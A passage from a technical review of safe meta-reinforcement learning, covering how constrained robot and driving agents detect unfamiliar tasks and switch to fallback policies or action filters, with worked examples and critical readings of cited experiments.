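The prior model comes from engineering knowledge and does not use recent experience, and a neural network corrects it. The planner simulates many outcomes of each candidate action sequence. It penalises a sequence if the chance of an unsafe state is too high under the full model, and again if it is too high under the prior model alone. It chooses the sequence whose worst outcomes have the best average, carries out the first action, and plans again.

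The second check matters most for unfamiliar tasks. Unlike the safety check in Li and colleagues' ISDAC, it does not depend on the inferred task, so a confident but wrong inference cannot disable it. However, it still needs a roughly correct prior model, and a large enough change in the physics would undermine both checks.

Chen and colleagues report that CASRL was safer and more robust than earlier methods, and that the prior check reduced violations most during early training. One of their two test problems was a pole on a cart, with the pole's length and both masses changing every episode. Their formulation draws the hidden parameters from a single distribution, so its "unseen" environments are in-distribution.

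Five years later, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tried to tighten the safety rules before conditions worsen. The test is a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise vary. The system, LILAC+, forecasts these conditions and compares how fast they are changing with how fast the agent has recently managed to adapt. It then limits the cost allowed at the next step to

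(remaining budget / remaining steps) / (1 + risk term + speed term).

With a budget of 2 left for 20 steps, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If the forecast adds 0.5 for dense traffic and 0.5 for changes that outpace the agent, the allowance drops to 0.05.

LILAC+ had fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and agents with fixed constraints, and it earned competitive reward, whether conditions stayed constant, changed in familiar ways or changed in ways held out from training. But its detector reads the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment barely tests whether an agent could recognise them. Its forecasts come from counts of past transitions and an assumption that conditions tend to persist. It has no counts for a condition that is not in its past data, so it would presumably predict no change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary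 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also forecasts the constraints, and names CASRL as one of its closest predecessors.

A second driving study, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), does compare a meta-trained policy with one given only ordinary pretraining. After adaptation, the meta-trained policy had no collisions in 5,000 scenarios, while the pretrained one had six. It also kept a larger distance from other vehicles and drove faster, though less smoothly. If the scenarios were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the scenarios came from only 50 tasks, so a single difficult task could account for all six collisions. The tasks were selected at random, so the study tests typical driving conditions more than unfamiliar ones.

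The diabetes, robot and highway-merging experiments all ran in simulation. Kwon and colleagues list physical robots as future work, and the diabetes study calls for validation with real clinical data before any deployment. A simulator can only vary the quantities its designers thought to include. A real robot with a worn gearbox may differ from its training in ways that scaling mass or friction cannot reproduce, and these experiments do not measure how a safe meta-trained controller would perform under such differences.

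## Detecting that a task is unfamiliar

An agent that noticed early that its task was unfamiliar could stop relying on what it had learned in training. Its confidence is a poor warning sign, as the robot on the polished floor showed. The robot had trained only on floors with slip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2, and after five slips in ten steps it was almost certain that it was on the 0.2 floor. To find out whether either probability is right, it has to check how well the better-fitting one predicts the data.

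### Testing the best-fitting known task

A goodness-of-fit test calculates how often a known task would produce data at least as extreme as the data observed. The robot would slip five or more times in ten steps with probability 0.033 on the 0.2 floor and about 0.00006 on the 0.05 floor. If the designer accepts false alarms in up to 5% of tests, both probabilities are low enough for the test to reject the known floors and raise an alarm.

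The test is less effective in the over-cautious case, where the known floors have slip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 and the true one has 0.02. The 0.2 floor produces no slips in ten steps with probability 0.107, so a robot that mistakes the true floor for the 0.2 floor gets no alarm. The robot would need 14 steps without a slip before the probability fell below 5%. If the robot responds to every alarm with more caution, it will give up even more reward on a floor that is safer than it estimates.

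A ten-step test with an alarm at five slips detects even the polished floor only 62% of the time. Detection rises to 87% with twenty steps and an alarm at eight slips, and to 95% with thirty steps and an alarm at eleven. All three thresholds keep false alarms on the 0.2 floor below 5%. To catch errors in both directions, a designer has to split that 5% between them. The ten-step test then needs six slips to raise an alarm, and it detects the polished floor only 38% of the time.

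The robot should test each known task separately. If a single model is instead trained on equal amounts of unlabeled data from the 0.05 and 0.2 floors, it will predict a slip probability of 0.125 everywhere. A 5% test based on that prediction raises an alarm at four or more slips in ten steps, which happens 12% of the time on the 0.2 floor, even though that floor is familiar.

### Delay, false alarms and costs already incurred

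A robot that repeats a 5% test after every step gets many chances to raise a false alarm. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running score g:

new g = max(0, g + e − ν − k).

Here e is the latest observation, ν its normal average and k a small allowance for chance. The alarm goes off when g reaches a threshold. For the robot, e is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise, and ν is 0.2. If k is 0.133 and everything is multiplied by 3 to give whole numbers, the score rises by 2 with each slip and falls by 1 with each firm step, but never below 0. The table gives exact averages for three thresholds.

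| Threshold | Steps until a false alarm on the 0.2 floor | Steps until an alarm on the polished floor | Slips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 91 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 658 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

If the robot is already on the walkway, where each slip counts 1 against a budget of 3, only the lowest threshold raises an alarm before the average robot exceeds the budget. That threshold also produces a false alarm every 27 steps on a familiar floor. On open ground, where slipping does no harm, the robot could safely use the highest threshold. It therefore matters a great deal whether an agent can gather evidence somewhere harmless.

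In a dark room, a robot can't detect an unfamiliar layout without collisions, because it can only find an obstacle by hitting it. In the centre-to-edge benchmark of Moeini and colleagues, the outermost ring has 32 cells, of which about five hold obstacles in a typical training room and about fifteen in a typical test room. If the cells are treated as independent, a robot that tries ten of them needs about five collisions to identify the room as unusual at the 5% significance level. Five collisions is half the largest collision budget in those tests.

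### Prediction error of a dynamics model

A real robot's observations are more complicated than a count of slips, so most detectors use a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next in normal conditions. The detector compares each prediction with the outcome and raises an alarm if the errors are too large.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested this idea in seven simulated environments. They ran a trained policy normally until a random moment, then either corrupted its sensors or changed the physics, for example by adding wind or altering gravity. They avoided changes that made the robot crash at once, since those are trivial to detect. Their main detector is an ensemble of five recurrent networks that each sample eight predictions. They feed the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual observation into a CUSUM test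 for change.

Danesh and Fern measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change is higher than a randomly chosen normal score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.87 across the environments for changed physics, and usually higher for corrupted sensors. The alarm came 3 to 7 steps after the physics changed, but it also went off on 7% to 16% of normal steps. They consider this false-alarm rate far too high for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude.

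The high false alarm rate also makes the delay look better than it is. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take about ten steps on average to raise its first alarm after a change. The delay of 3 to 7 steps is only somewhat shorter.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider et al., 2023) introduced the detector PEDM. PEDM samples predictions from an ensemble and scores each transition by the smallest error among them, so a transition counts as strange only if no sample comes close to it. This loosely resembles testing the best-fitting known task.

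Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared PEDM with seven other detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar landing task. They found that the usual way of measuring accuracy, which compares late scores in an episode with early ones, can make a useless detector look good, because many detectors' scores rise or fall during an episode even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 by that method. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the score at the same time step of an undisturbed episode. Danesh and Fern compared scores within the same episode, so this problem may have affected their figures too.

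PEDM had the highest AUROC in the corrected comparison, at 0.87, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the disturbance began. Its threshold was the largest score on a held-out set of normal data, which prevents nearly all false alarms but also suppresses most real ones.

Small changes in physics were hard to detect. When each change in the lander's state was 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.61. It reached 0.93 only when the changes were more than twice the normal size. A small change in physics can still make an agent break a safety limit if the agent is operating close to that limit.

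### A comparison of fifteen detectors

The same group's larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. For nearly all detectors, the group set the threshold so that about 5% of normal steps would raise an alarm. The table gives average results for seven of the detectors. The fourth column shows how often a detector would raise a false alarm if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps.

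| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | likelihood of a transition under a forward and a backward model | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |
| PEDM | smallest error among sampled predictions | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single dynamics model | prediction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 |
| DEXTER | unusual patterns in recent observations | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 |
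| Ensemble disagreement | spread of several models' predictions | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance of the state from the normal average | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 |
| CUSUM on states | accumulated deviation from the normal average | 0.740 | 50.5% | 183 |

ACTI, the group's own method, uses a forward model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model that predicts the previous state from the next one. It takes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, measures how far that difference is from its normal value at that point in the episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

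The backward model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Averaging was more useful. For medium-strength disturbances, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

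With alarms on 5% of normal steps, a random detector would take about 20 steps to raise an alarm if the alarms were independent, so ACTI's 11 steps is again only a moderate improvement. But false alarms tend to cluster, which would make a random detector slower.

The results are also weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics than the number of environments suggests. The averages cover only the four disturbances that Mittag and colleagues could apply in a comparable way in every environment. Three of these corrupt the recorded observations after the episode ends, and only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affects what the robot does. Changed dynamics met this condition in only some environments, so the averages exclude them. Other disturbances remained hard to detect, and when observations arrived a few steps late, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 in two environments.

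*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis et al., 2024) presents DEXTER, which computes many statistics of recent observations and detects unusual combinations. A version with a CUSUM took 132 steps to raise an alarm instead of 46, partly because its threshold was set from the highest score in each normal episode. DEXTER also takes 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, compared with under 2 microseconds for ACTI.

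Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *DEEDEE* that much simpler statistics can be enough. Their detector uses only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives, with about a 600th of the computation. However, an average over a complete episode can't be computed until the episode ends, and by then the agent may have exceeded its budget.

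### Ensemble disagreement and distance between tasks

An ensemble of networks trained on the same normal data can also provide a warning before anything happens, because the networks' predictions tend to agree where that data was plentiful and differ elsewhere. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical parameters or corrupted images and found that ensembles detected the changes best of the three uncertainty estimation methods they tested.

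Disagreement between the networks is less suitable for detecting a hidden change in physics. On the polished floor, the robot's positions and steps are ordinary, so the networks may all predict that it probably won't slip. Repeated slips don't change their agreement unless the networks also take the robot's recent history as input. Prediction error depends on the outcome, which may be why it did better in the comparison of fifteen detectors. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant et al., 2025) also takes outcomes into account by defining an unfamiliar transition by a change in its probability, and it uses conformal prediction to provide a statistical guarantee.

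A meta-trained agent offers another possible signal, because its encoder has already turned recent experience into a vector that represents the task. A designer could record the vectors for all the training tasks and compute how far the current one, μ, lies from them:

d² = (μ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ − m),

where m is the average of the training vectors and S is their covariance. With a single number instead of a vector, d is simply the distance from the average in standard deviations.

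This could work for Kwon and colleagues' function encoder, whose coefficients can fall outside the training range. In the earlier icy-floor example, if the training coefficients were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the ice's coefficient of 0.98 would be about 2.4 standard deviations above their average.

A distance alarm is less promising for PEARL-style encoders, which can turn conflicting evidence into a vector in the middle of the familiar region. It would probably also have failed to trigger in Lee and Chung's grid, where the vectors for the test tasks lay between those for the training tasks. Mittag and colleagues compared methods that use distances between states, but none that use distances between task vectors, so they provide no accuracy figures for this alarm.

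For agents like VariBAD, monitoring the decoder's error during the test, as Zintgraf and colleagues suggested, would make more sense because the error measures how well the inferred task explains the data. In Lee and Chung's grid, the ordinary decoder never predicted a reward at a test goal, so the error would have been obvious once the agent reached such a goal. Before that, the agent could infer that the task was unfamiliar only by visiting all 18 training goals and finding no reward.

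### Changes in costs

A detector that predicts only movement cannot recognise a new speed limit. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent problem with rewards. None of their fifteen detectors uses the reward, and when they changed only the reward, every score stayed the same. A CUSUM detector that used the reward detected the change, with an AUROC that rose from 0.51 for the smallest change to 0.96 for the largest.

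To detect a changed constraint, an agent needs a model that predicts costs. The agent usually has to incur some costs before it can notice that they are higher than predicted. If the budget is zero, the first cost already exceeds it.

An unusually low cost is also evidence that a task is unfamiliar, and it would help to correct excessive caution. But an agent that already runs well below every speed limit it knows will incur no costs whether or not the true limit is familiar. It can discover that the limit is higher only by running faster, which it has learned not to do.

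### Adapting only to familiar data

Some offline meta-reinforcement learning methods use a detector to choose which data the agent learns from. In this setting, the agent trains on recorded data and interacts with a live environment only during testing.

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) explains why an agent meta-trained on recorded data can misidentify even a familiar task. The recordings usually come from separate policies, each already able to perform its own task. In its first test episode, the agent hasn't yet identified the task, so it behaves differently from all of these policies. Its encoder then receives data unlike the data it was trained on and may infer the wrong task.

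The paper's method, IDAQ, adapts in a loop:

1. The agent draws a possible task from its current belief and acts as if that task were the true one.
2. An uncertainty measure scores how familiar the resulting experience looks.
3. The agent updates its belief using only the experience that looks familiar, then draws another task.

The theory behind IDAQ gives a performance guarantee for adaptation with familiar episodes. According to the theory, unfamiliar episodes can make the agent misjudge how good its policy is. The guarantee concerns reward, and IDAQ has no cost limit. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) applies in-distribution adaptation to the safe version of the problem.

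This kind of selection rule helps when the task is familiar and only some of the data are strange. If the task itself is unfamiliar, there may be no familiar data to select, and the outcome depends on the threshold. With a fixed threshold, the agent could discard all the data and keep its starting belief. It would then keep trying one known task after another, incurring costs each time. With a relative threshold, such as the most familiar tenth of all episodes, some data always pass, and the agent could become confident based on whatever data looked least strange.

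Selecting which data to keep can also hide evidence that the task is new. Suppose the robot on the polished floor keeps only the ten-step walks that pass the 5% test, which are those with at most four slips. About 38% of its walks pass, and these average 3.4 slips instead of 5. From these walks, the robot would estimate a slip probability of 0.34. The true value is 0.5, so the estimate is much closer than it should be to the known floor's value of 0.2.

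The robot discards only 3% of its walks on the 0.2 floor but 62% on the polished floor, so the discard rate would reveal the problem. A designer who uses such a filter should therefore also monitor how much it rejects. The rejected episodes still count towards the cost, because any collisions in them still happened.

### Evidence for constrained meta-trained agents

All the detection rates and delays given above come from ordinary agents, each trained for one environment and then left unchanged, with no limit on cost. For meta-trained agents with a cost limit, the evidence is much thinner:

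| Method | Tested on a constrained meta-trained agent? | Use for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, ensemble disagreement, state distance and CUSUM, as compared by Mittag and colleagues | no | alarm, with measured accuracy and delay |
| In-distribution selection by Guan and colleagues | yes | chooses data for adaptation |
| Elimination test by Ni and Kamgarpour | yes, on familiar tasks only | discards candidate policies |
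| Ensemble cost critic by Kwon and colleagues | yes, including unfamiliar layouts | filters actions |

In their robot experiments, Kwon and colleagues used the adaptive safety margin only to filter actions, but a margin that kept widening could also signal that a task is unfamiliar. Moeini and colleagues trained and tested SCARED without a separate detector. Li and colleagues did not test whether their encoder's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar tasks. No published experiment appears to measure how quickly or reliably a detector recognises an unfamiliar task for a constrained meta-trained agent.

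The results for ordinary agents may not hold for meta-trained ones. Calibrating ACTI requires the normal score at each time step, which Mittag and colleagues estimated from 20 undisturbed episodes of a fixed policy. A meta-trained agent changes its behaviour as it adapts, and a large prediction error early in a new task may be normal. An agent like SCARED also behaves differently under different budgets. The designer would need to estimate normal scores for the whole adaptation period, across many tasks and budgets, and the wider range of these scores could hide real changes.

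Even the shortest detection delays would be long compared with some of the cost budgets in the safety benchmarks. ACTI's average delay is 11 steps. If each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, an agent that speeds throughout that delay will reach a cost of 11. The budgets in the re-run of SCARED's speed-limit tasks were 5 at most.

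## Fallback policies and action filters

An alarm helps only if the agent then does something safer. It can switch to a conservative fallback policy, or keep its usual policy and check each action before carrying it out.

### When to switch and when to switch back

The simplest rule switches to a fallback when a novelty or uncertainty score reaches a threshold, which a designer can set to limit either false alarms or misses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) sets the threshold from familiar data, so that the fallback rarely triggers when nothing is wrong. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity networks, limits misses. It collects held-out states where the learned policy does much worse than a reference policy, then picks a threshold that catches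 a chosen share of them. With 100 such states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold lies just above the scores of the five least uncertain ones. A conventional optimiser takes over when a state's score reaches the threshold. Neither method limits misses on kinds of task absent from its calibration data.

The system also needs a rule for returning to the usual policy. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the fallback stays in control once it has started, and it sometimes starts when the usual controller would have remained safe. With the middle CUSUM threshold from the previous section, a robot on a familiar floor raises a false alarm after 91 steps on average, so under this rule it would spend about nine tenths of a 1,000-step run in fallback. Mittag and colleagues note that false alarms can also lead human operators to ignore real ones.

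Returning as soon as the alarm clears has the opposite problem. Suppose the robot on the polished floor stands still after an alarm, and its detector counts each motionless step as a step without a slip. With the lowest threshold, the score falls to zero within five steps, although the floor has not changed. The robot then walks on and slips another 2.8 times on average before the next alarm. On a long walkway, it averages 5.6 slips by the second alarm, which exceeds its budget of 3. A better rule would require evidence from normal walking somewhere harmless, or a model that has since learned the new floor.

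### Safe on the new task and early enough

A fallback can keep the agent within its budget only if two conditions hold. It must be safe on the new task, starting from wherever it takes over. It must also take over while there is enough budget left:

cost so far + cost before the switch takes effect + cost of the fallback from there ≤ budget.

The first condition is difficult to guarantee on an unfamiliar task. Ni and Kamgarpour's safe policy π_s meets it only near the tasks in their cover. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a feasible fallback action exists. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes FORTRESS, a system that uses foundation models to generate fallbacks while the robot is running. FORTRESS accepts a new fallback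 if it is not close to a known failure state, which does not protect against unrecorded failures.

For the second condition, the Fallback-Safe MPC method keeps a plan for reaching a safe recovery region feasible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds the budget into the switching rule. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, estimates how much further cost the agent would incur if it took that action and then followed the conservative policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far, with later costs discounted, and if the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy acts instead. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes an allowance that grows when an ensemble of networks disagrees about what will happen.

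Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and the predicted further cost is 2.5. With an allowance of 1 for disagreement between the networks, the total is 9.5, and the usual policy acts. If the networks disagree more and the allowance rises to 2, the total is 10.5, and the conservative policy takes over. SOOPER therefore doesn't have to wait for a detector to collect evidence of novelty. It repeats the check at every step, so control can also return to the usual policy.

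Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode during learning stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the true dynamics belong to a set of plausible models, and that the conservative fallback policy satisfies the constraint under every model in the set. If an unfamiliar task's dynamics lie outside the set, the fallback may be unsafe, and the agent may underestimate its cost and switch to it too late.

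In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the conservative policy under altered dynamics and let SOOPER continue learning under the true ones. In all five, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and it earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy and satisfied the constraint throughout. This is good evidence that a fallback can work when the dynamics are somewhat wrong, but the agent was not meta-trained, and its fallback was designed to tolerate this kind of mismatch.

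A fallback can also guard against an agent achieving too little. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) presents a wrapper that chooses at each step between a base policy and a fallback known to reach the goal. The paper proves that the combination also reaches the goal under certain assumptions, but this guarantee does not limit the cost incurred on the way.

### Caution in navigation and driving

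*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early system with a novelty-triggered fallback. A robot navigates by camera with the help of a neural network. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each image, and it does this poorly for images unlike those it trained on. When the reconstruction is poor, the robot treats the image as novel and reverts to a safe baseline behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot travelled 50% faster than the baseline.

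While the robot moves cautiously, it collects training data from the new environment. *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, reports that the system can start with no training and gradually expand the set of environments it treats as familiar. The robot therefore returns to faster driving as it learns, without a timer or a human decision.

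The approach depends on the novelty being visible. A polished floor may look like any other floor, and a robot in a dark room cannot see the obstacles. Richter and Roy also had a conventional planner as a baseline that was safe in new buildings. Such planners stay within the part of the map that the robot has already observed, which requires no training data. For a robot that cannot sense obstacles, the closest equivalent is to stand still.

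Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, made the usual planner cautious instead of adding a separate fallback. Their method, CARL, appeared earlier as a comparison for MESA. It trains an ensemble, usually of five networks, on many simulated environments to predict both the next state and the chance of a catastrophe, such as a car touching the edge of the road. In a new environment, it scores each possible plan as

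predicted reward − λ × predicted number of catastrophic steps.

CARL estimates the chance of a catastrophe at a given step as the share of networks that put its probability above a threshold β, normally 0.5. If two of the five networks predict a catastrophe at one step of a plan, the penalty is at least 20,000, compared with a bonus of 100 for completing the driving task. CARL keeps training the networks on data from the new environment, so their predictions become more certain and unnecessary caution fades.

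Zhang and colleagues tested CARL well outside its training range. The training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide, and the widest test car was 0.2. At that width, only CARL turned the corner within ten episodes of adaptation, by driving more slowly and taking a wider turn. With a two-legged runner whose front foot was disabled, CARL had the fewest catastrophes and earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same planner without caution. A version of MAML did poorly even with 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes.

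Caution was much less effective in the pole-balancing task. The training poles had lengths between 0.4 and 0.8. At test lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the fall. Within the training range, CARL earned slightly less reward than the planner without caution, both in pole balancing and in driving.

The driving task also shows that refusing to act can be unsafe. Lowering β to 0.25 makes CARL more cautious, because a network then classifies a catastrophe as likely at a lower probability. With this setting, the car often refused to make the turn and sometimes hit other road boundaries instead, which it had not encountered in training. Pole balancing has no safe way to stop, since the pole falls if the cart stops moving. A designer therefore has to test the fallback on the new kind of task as carefully as the usual policy.

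### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Seo and colleagues combine a detector and a fallback in one action filter. A robot learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions in a compressed form. It uses this model to learn a safety value for each situation and a fallback policy that keeps the value as high as possible. If the usual policy proposes an action whose predicted result has too low a safety value, the filter replaces it with the fallback's action.

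A filter like this can fail on hazards that its world model has not learned. In one example, a simulated car drives towards a forbidden region that never appeared in the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe position elsewhere, so the filter lets it continue. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the disagreement between several networks and treat any prediction with disagreement above a calibrated threshold as a failure, just like a collision. The fallback then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

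They tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top one fall. The table shows results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known hazards and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
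| Same, but with ordinary randomness included in the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the detector cut failures from 30% to 20%, but most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts, so success rose by only four percentage points. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but was so cautious that it succeeded less often than the robot with no filter. The threshold also affects how many unsafe states the filter recognises. In a simpler driving task, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of them, but this fell to 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

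The filter with the detector prevented more falls than the filter without it when a real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. However, the method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation. It keeps the robot in familiar situations, but an agent whose whole task is unfamiliar may have none nearby.

### The Q-Barrier shield

Kwon and colleagues built an action filter called Q-Barrier for SCARED, the in-context agent from the centre-to-edge tests. Q-Barrier learns during the same meta-training as the policy, and the parameters of both stay fixed during the test.

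An encoder turns the current state and the history into a vector. From this vector, four networks, the cost critics, each estimate how much more cost the episode will incur if the agent takes a given action. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates, to reduce the risk of underestimating the cost, and calculates a margin:

margin = remaining budget − highest predicted cost.

If the margin is zero or more, the shield leaves the action's weight unchanged. If it is negative, the action is predicted to overspend, and the soft version of the shield reduces its probability:

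new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−predicted overspend).

The hard version removes every action with a negative margin. If no action is left, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose a robot in the dark room has 3 collisions left in its budget and is choosing between three moves. For the move to the right, the four critics predict costs of 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Their average, 3, would just fit the budget, but the shield uses the highest prediction, 5, which exceeds it.

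| Move | Original probability | Highest predicted cost | Margin | Soft shield | Hard shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 5 | −2 | 17% | 0% |
| Up | 30% | 2 | 1 | 62% | 75% |
| Wait | 10% | 1 | 2 | 21% | 25% |

With 5 or more collisions left, all three margins would be non-negative, and the original probabilities would not change. A-Lag, by contrast, predicts only the cost of the next step. In continuous environments the shield cannot check every action, so it samples eight from the policy and chooses from those.

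The version Kwon and colleagues tested is more lenient than this formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the dark room and speed-limit tasks, and by 1.5 for the Point and Car robots. If one unit of the critics' internal cost equals one collision, the robot's 3 remaining collisions count as 3.75, and the probability of moving right is 30% instead of 17%.

A simpler rule than the shield penalises all predicted cost, however much budget is left. In simplified dark-room models with equal penalty strength, the shield had a return of 0.77 and a cost of 1.75, while the simpler rule had a return of 0.63 and a cost of 1.83. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the shield's cost to 0.95 but cut its return to 0.22.

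### The one-step bound

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the margin can shrink:

next margin ≥ current margin − critic error − L × ε.

The current margin is the margin of the action the agent takes. The next margin is the largest margin available at the following step, so if it is zero or more, at least one action there is predicted to fit the budget. The critic error is how much the immediate cost plus the lowest predicted cost afterwards exceeds the original prediction. ε is the largest error in predicting the next vector, and L is the maximum rate at which the critics' estimates can change with that vector.

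Suppose the robot moves up, with a predicted cost of 2 and a margin of 1, and hits an obstacle, which incurs a cost of 1. From the predicted next state, the lowest predicted cost of any action is 1.5. The original prediction should have been at least 2.5, so the critic error is 0.5. If L × ε is 0.2, the next margin is at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the robot still has a move predicted to fit the budget.

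Adding up these steps gives a bound for the whole episode:

episode cost − budget ≤ sum of (selection gap + critic error + L × ε) − initial margin.

The selection gap is the difference between the predicted cost of the chosen action and the lowest predicted cost among the available actions. For example, moving up instead of waiting adds 1. If the three terms add up to 0.1 per step on average and the initial margin is 0, a 30-step episode can exceed its budget by up to 3.

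This inequality can also hold on an unfamiliar task, because its error terms describe what happens on that task. But it does not bound those errors, and the agent cannot measure them before it acts. Kwon and colleagues state that the result does not certify the safety of the complete system, since the soft shield may still choose actions with negative margins.

The critics made related errors during the tests. In the dark room, their prediction was at least as high as the immediate cost plus the discounted prediction of later cost in 72% of steps. The figure was about 90% for Point, Car and Ant, and 71% for HalfCheetah. Using the highest of the four estimates instead of their average raised the dark-room figure from 67% to 72% but slightly lowered those for Point and HalfCheetah. Without matching figures for training tasks, it is unclear how much of the error comes from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity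 can't explain all of it, because the HalfCheetah test tasks are in-distribution.

### Results with the shield

The table compares SCARED with and without the shield, averaged over 100 test tasks. As before, the costs exclude the first two episodes for Point and the first for Car.

| Environment | Test tasks | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
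| Dark room | out of distribution | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Point | out of distribution | – | – | 4.0 | 2.99 |
| Car | out of distribution | – | – | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| HalfCheetah | same range | 252.75 | 154.26 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Ant | same range | 247.8 | 324.36 | 1.34 | 0.34 |

The dark-room result is the best evidence that a filter can help on unfamiliar layouts. With the filter, the robot reached the goal more often and had about half as many collisions. At a budget near 1, its total return over 50 episodes was more than 40, compared with less than 10 for SCARED alone.

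However, not all of this improvement comes from filtering actions. Training the shield also teaches the encoder to predict the next state, reward and cost, which may help the policy. Kwon and colleagues separated the two effects in the dark room (the figures for the full system differ slightly from those above):

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Prediction training, no shield | 0.81 | 2.00 |
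| Shield, no prediction training | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Prediction training alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain in return but raised the cost, and the shield alone did not lower it. The large reduction in cost appeared only when the critics could use the better encoder. A version with both components and a single critic had a return of 0.77 and a cost of 1.24, so taking the highest of several estimates also helped.

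The Point and Car robots had higher costs with the shield than without it in the earliest episodes. Their costs were lower with the shield only from the third episode for Point and the second for Car. The shielded robots also earned more reward early on, so part of the extra cost may come from exploring further. In a separate comparison that varied the budget and averaged cost over the whole adaptation period, the shield lowered cost by only 2% for Point and 1% for Car, while total return rose by 36% and 10%. The higher early costs are a serious drawback if the budget applies to each episode separately.

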